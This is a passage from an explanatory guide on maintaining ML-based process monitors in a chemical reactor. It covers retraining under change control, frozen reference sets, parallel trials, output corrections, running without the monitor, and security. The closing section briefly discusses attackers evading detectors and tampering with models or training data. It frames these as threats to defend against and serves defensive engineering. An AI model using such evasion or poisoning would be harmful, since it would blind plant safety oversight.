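2. The engineer opens a management-of-change record, which gives the reason for retraining, the data, the effect on the alarm limit and the name of the person who must approve it.
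3. The engineer trains the new model on data from recently calibrated instruments, and includes older records of startups and rare products so that it doesn't forget them.
4. The new model runs on a frozen reference set, which includes the six-month silent trial and the inserted faults. It must do no worse on any type of fault.
5. The old and new models run in parallel for four weeks, and operators receive only the old model's alerts.
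6. The engineer switches to the new model during steady production, and keeps the old model, its limit and its input settings together so that the shift team can restore them in minutes.

The frozen reference set would reveal the thermometer's drift. After 30 weeks, the retrained model associates the lower water flow with 120 °C. When it runs on the original records, which have higher flow, it predicts about 117 °C, so a residual of 3 °C appears throughout data known to be normal. If the plant has changed for a good reason, such as a new cooling pump, the engineer can add a second reference set and record why the first no longer applies, since replacing the first set without a record would remove the protection against drift.

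Running the new model in parallel for four weeks can reveal only large problems. If the model meets its budget of one false alarm a week, it has about a 2% chance of producing nine or more in that time. But the reactor will have only about one real upset in four weeks, so detection has to be tested on the reference set.

A company can sometimes correct a model without retraining it. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and add a limited correction to its output, because they note that changing a validated model's parameters invalidates its certification. A language model reads maintenance logs and shift reports to judge whether the problem is likely to be a fixed offset, a wrong scale, a change in the feed, a slower response or a changed relationship with the output. When the evidence is weak, the software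 uses the original prediction. The method cut average errors by more than 20% in the main tests, on a mineral-thickening process and simulated penicillin production.

Correcting a soft sensor's estimate is safer than correcting a monitor's baseline for normal operation. If the reactor's monitor used a baseline correction, the engineer should limit the total correction since the last calibration, because a limit on each week's change would let the baseline keep following a slow drift. With a total limit of 1 °C, the correction would stop growing after 10 weeks and the residual would start to rise.

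### Running without the monitor

Repairing a model can take much longer than repairing a sensor. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that in regulated manufacturing, a correction can take weeks to months because the staff who notice the model's errors cannot retrain it themselves. The plant has to be able to run safely without the model during that time.

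The reactor's monitor receives no credit in the hazard analysis, so production can continue when it is unavailable. Operators go back to checking the cooling trend every hour, and the crew cleans the cooling surfaces on the fixed schedule. If the plant has lengthened any inspection interval because of the monitor, it restores the old interval at once. The shift handover should record that the monitor is off, and a manager should review the arrangement after 30 days, because people may have stopped noticing the monitor's absence by then.

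CISA and its partners advise buyers to specify in the contract when operators may disable a product's AI features, and to ask whether the product can run without constant access to the vendor's network. They also recommend keeping a backup from which staff can restore a known good state. At the reactor, that backup should include the software that prepares the data, since an old model may fail with new column names or units.

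### Deliberate manipulation

Detection rates measured on ordinary faults, such as pump failures and fouling, do not hold against an attacker who studies the detector, because an attacker, unlike a fault, can change their behaviour to avoid an alert. Good results on ordinary faults are therefore no evidence of security. To test detectors for security, Blakely designed disturbances around what an attacker might do.

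CISA and its partners recommend access controls, encryption, regular security audits and authorised tests by specialists who look for weaknesses in the AI system. They want companies to log the system's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines, so investigators can trace what happened. Incident plans should cover attacks on the model as well as ordinary failures.

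The procedures for catching honest mistakes also help against deliberate tampering. Testing the model on a frozen reference set, stored where the retraining software cannot change it, can reveal that someone has altered the model or trained it on false data. An instrument with its own data link provides a comparison when the main readings are in doubt. If the reactor's trip accepts no commands from the monitor, someone who takes control of the monitor cannot use it to disable the shutdown.
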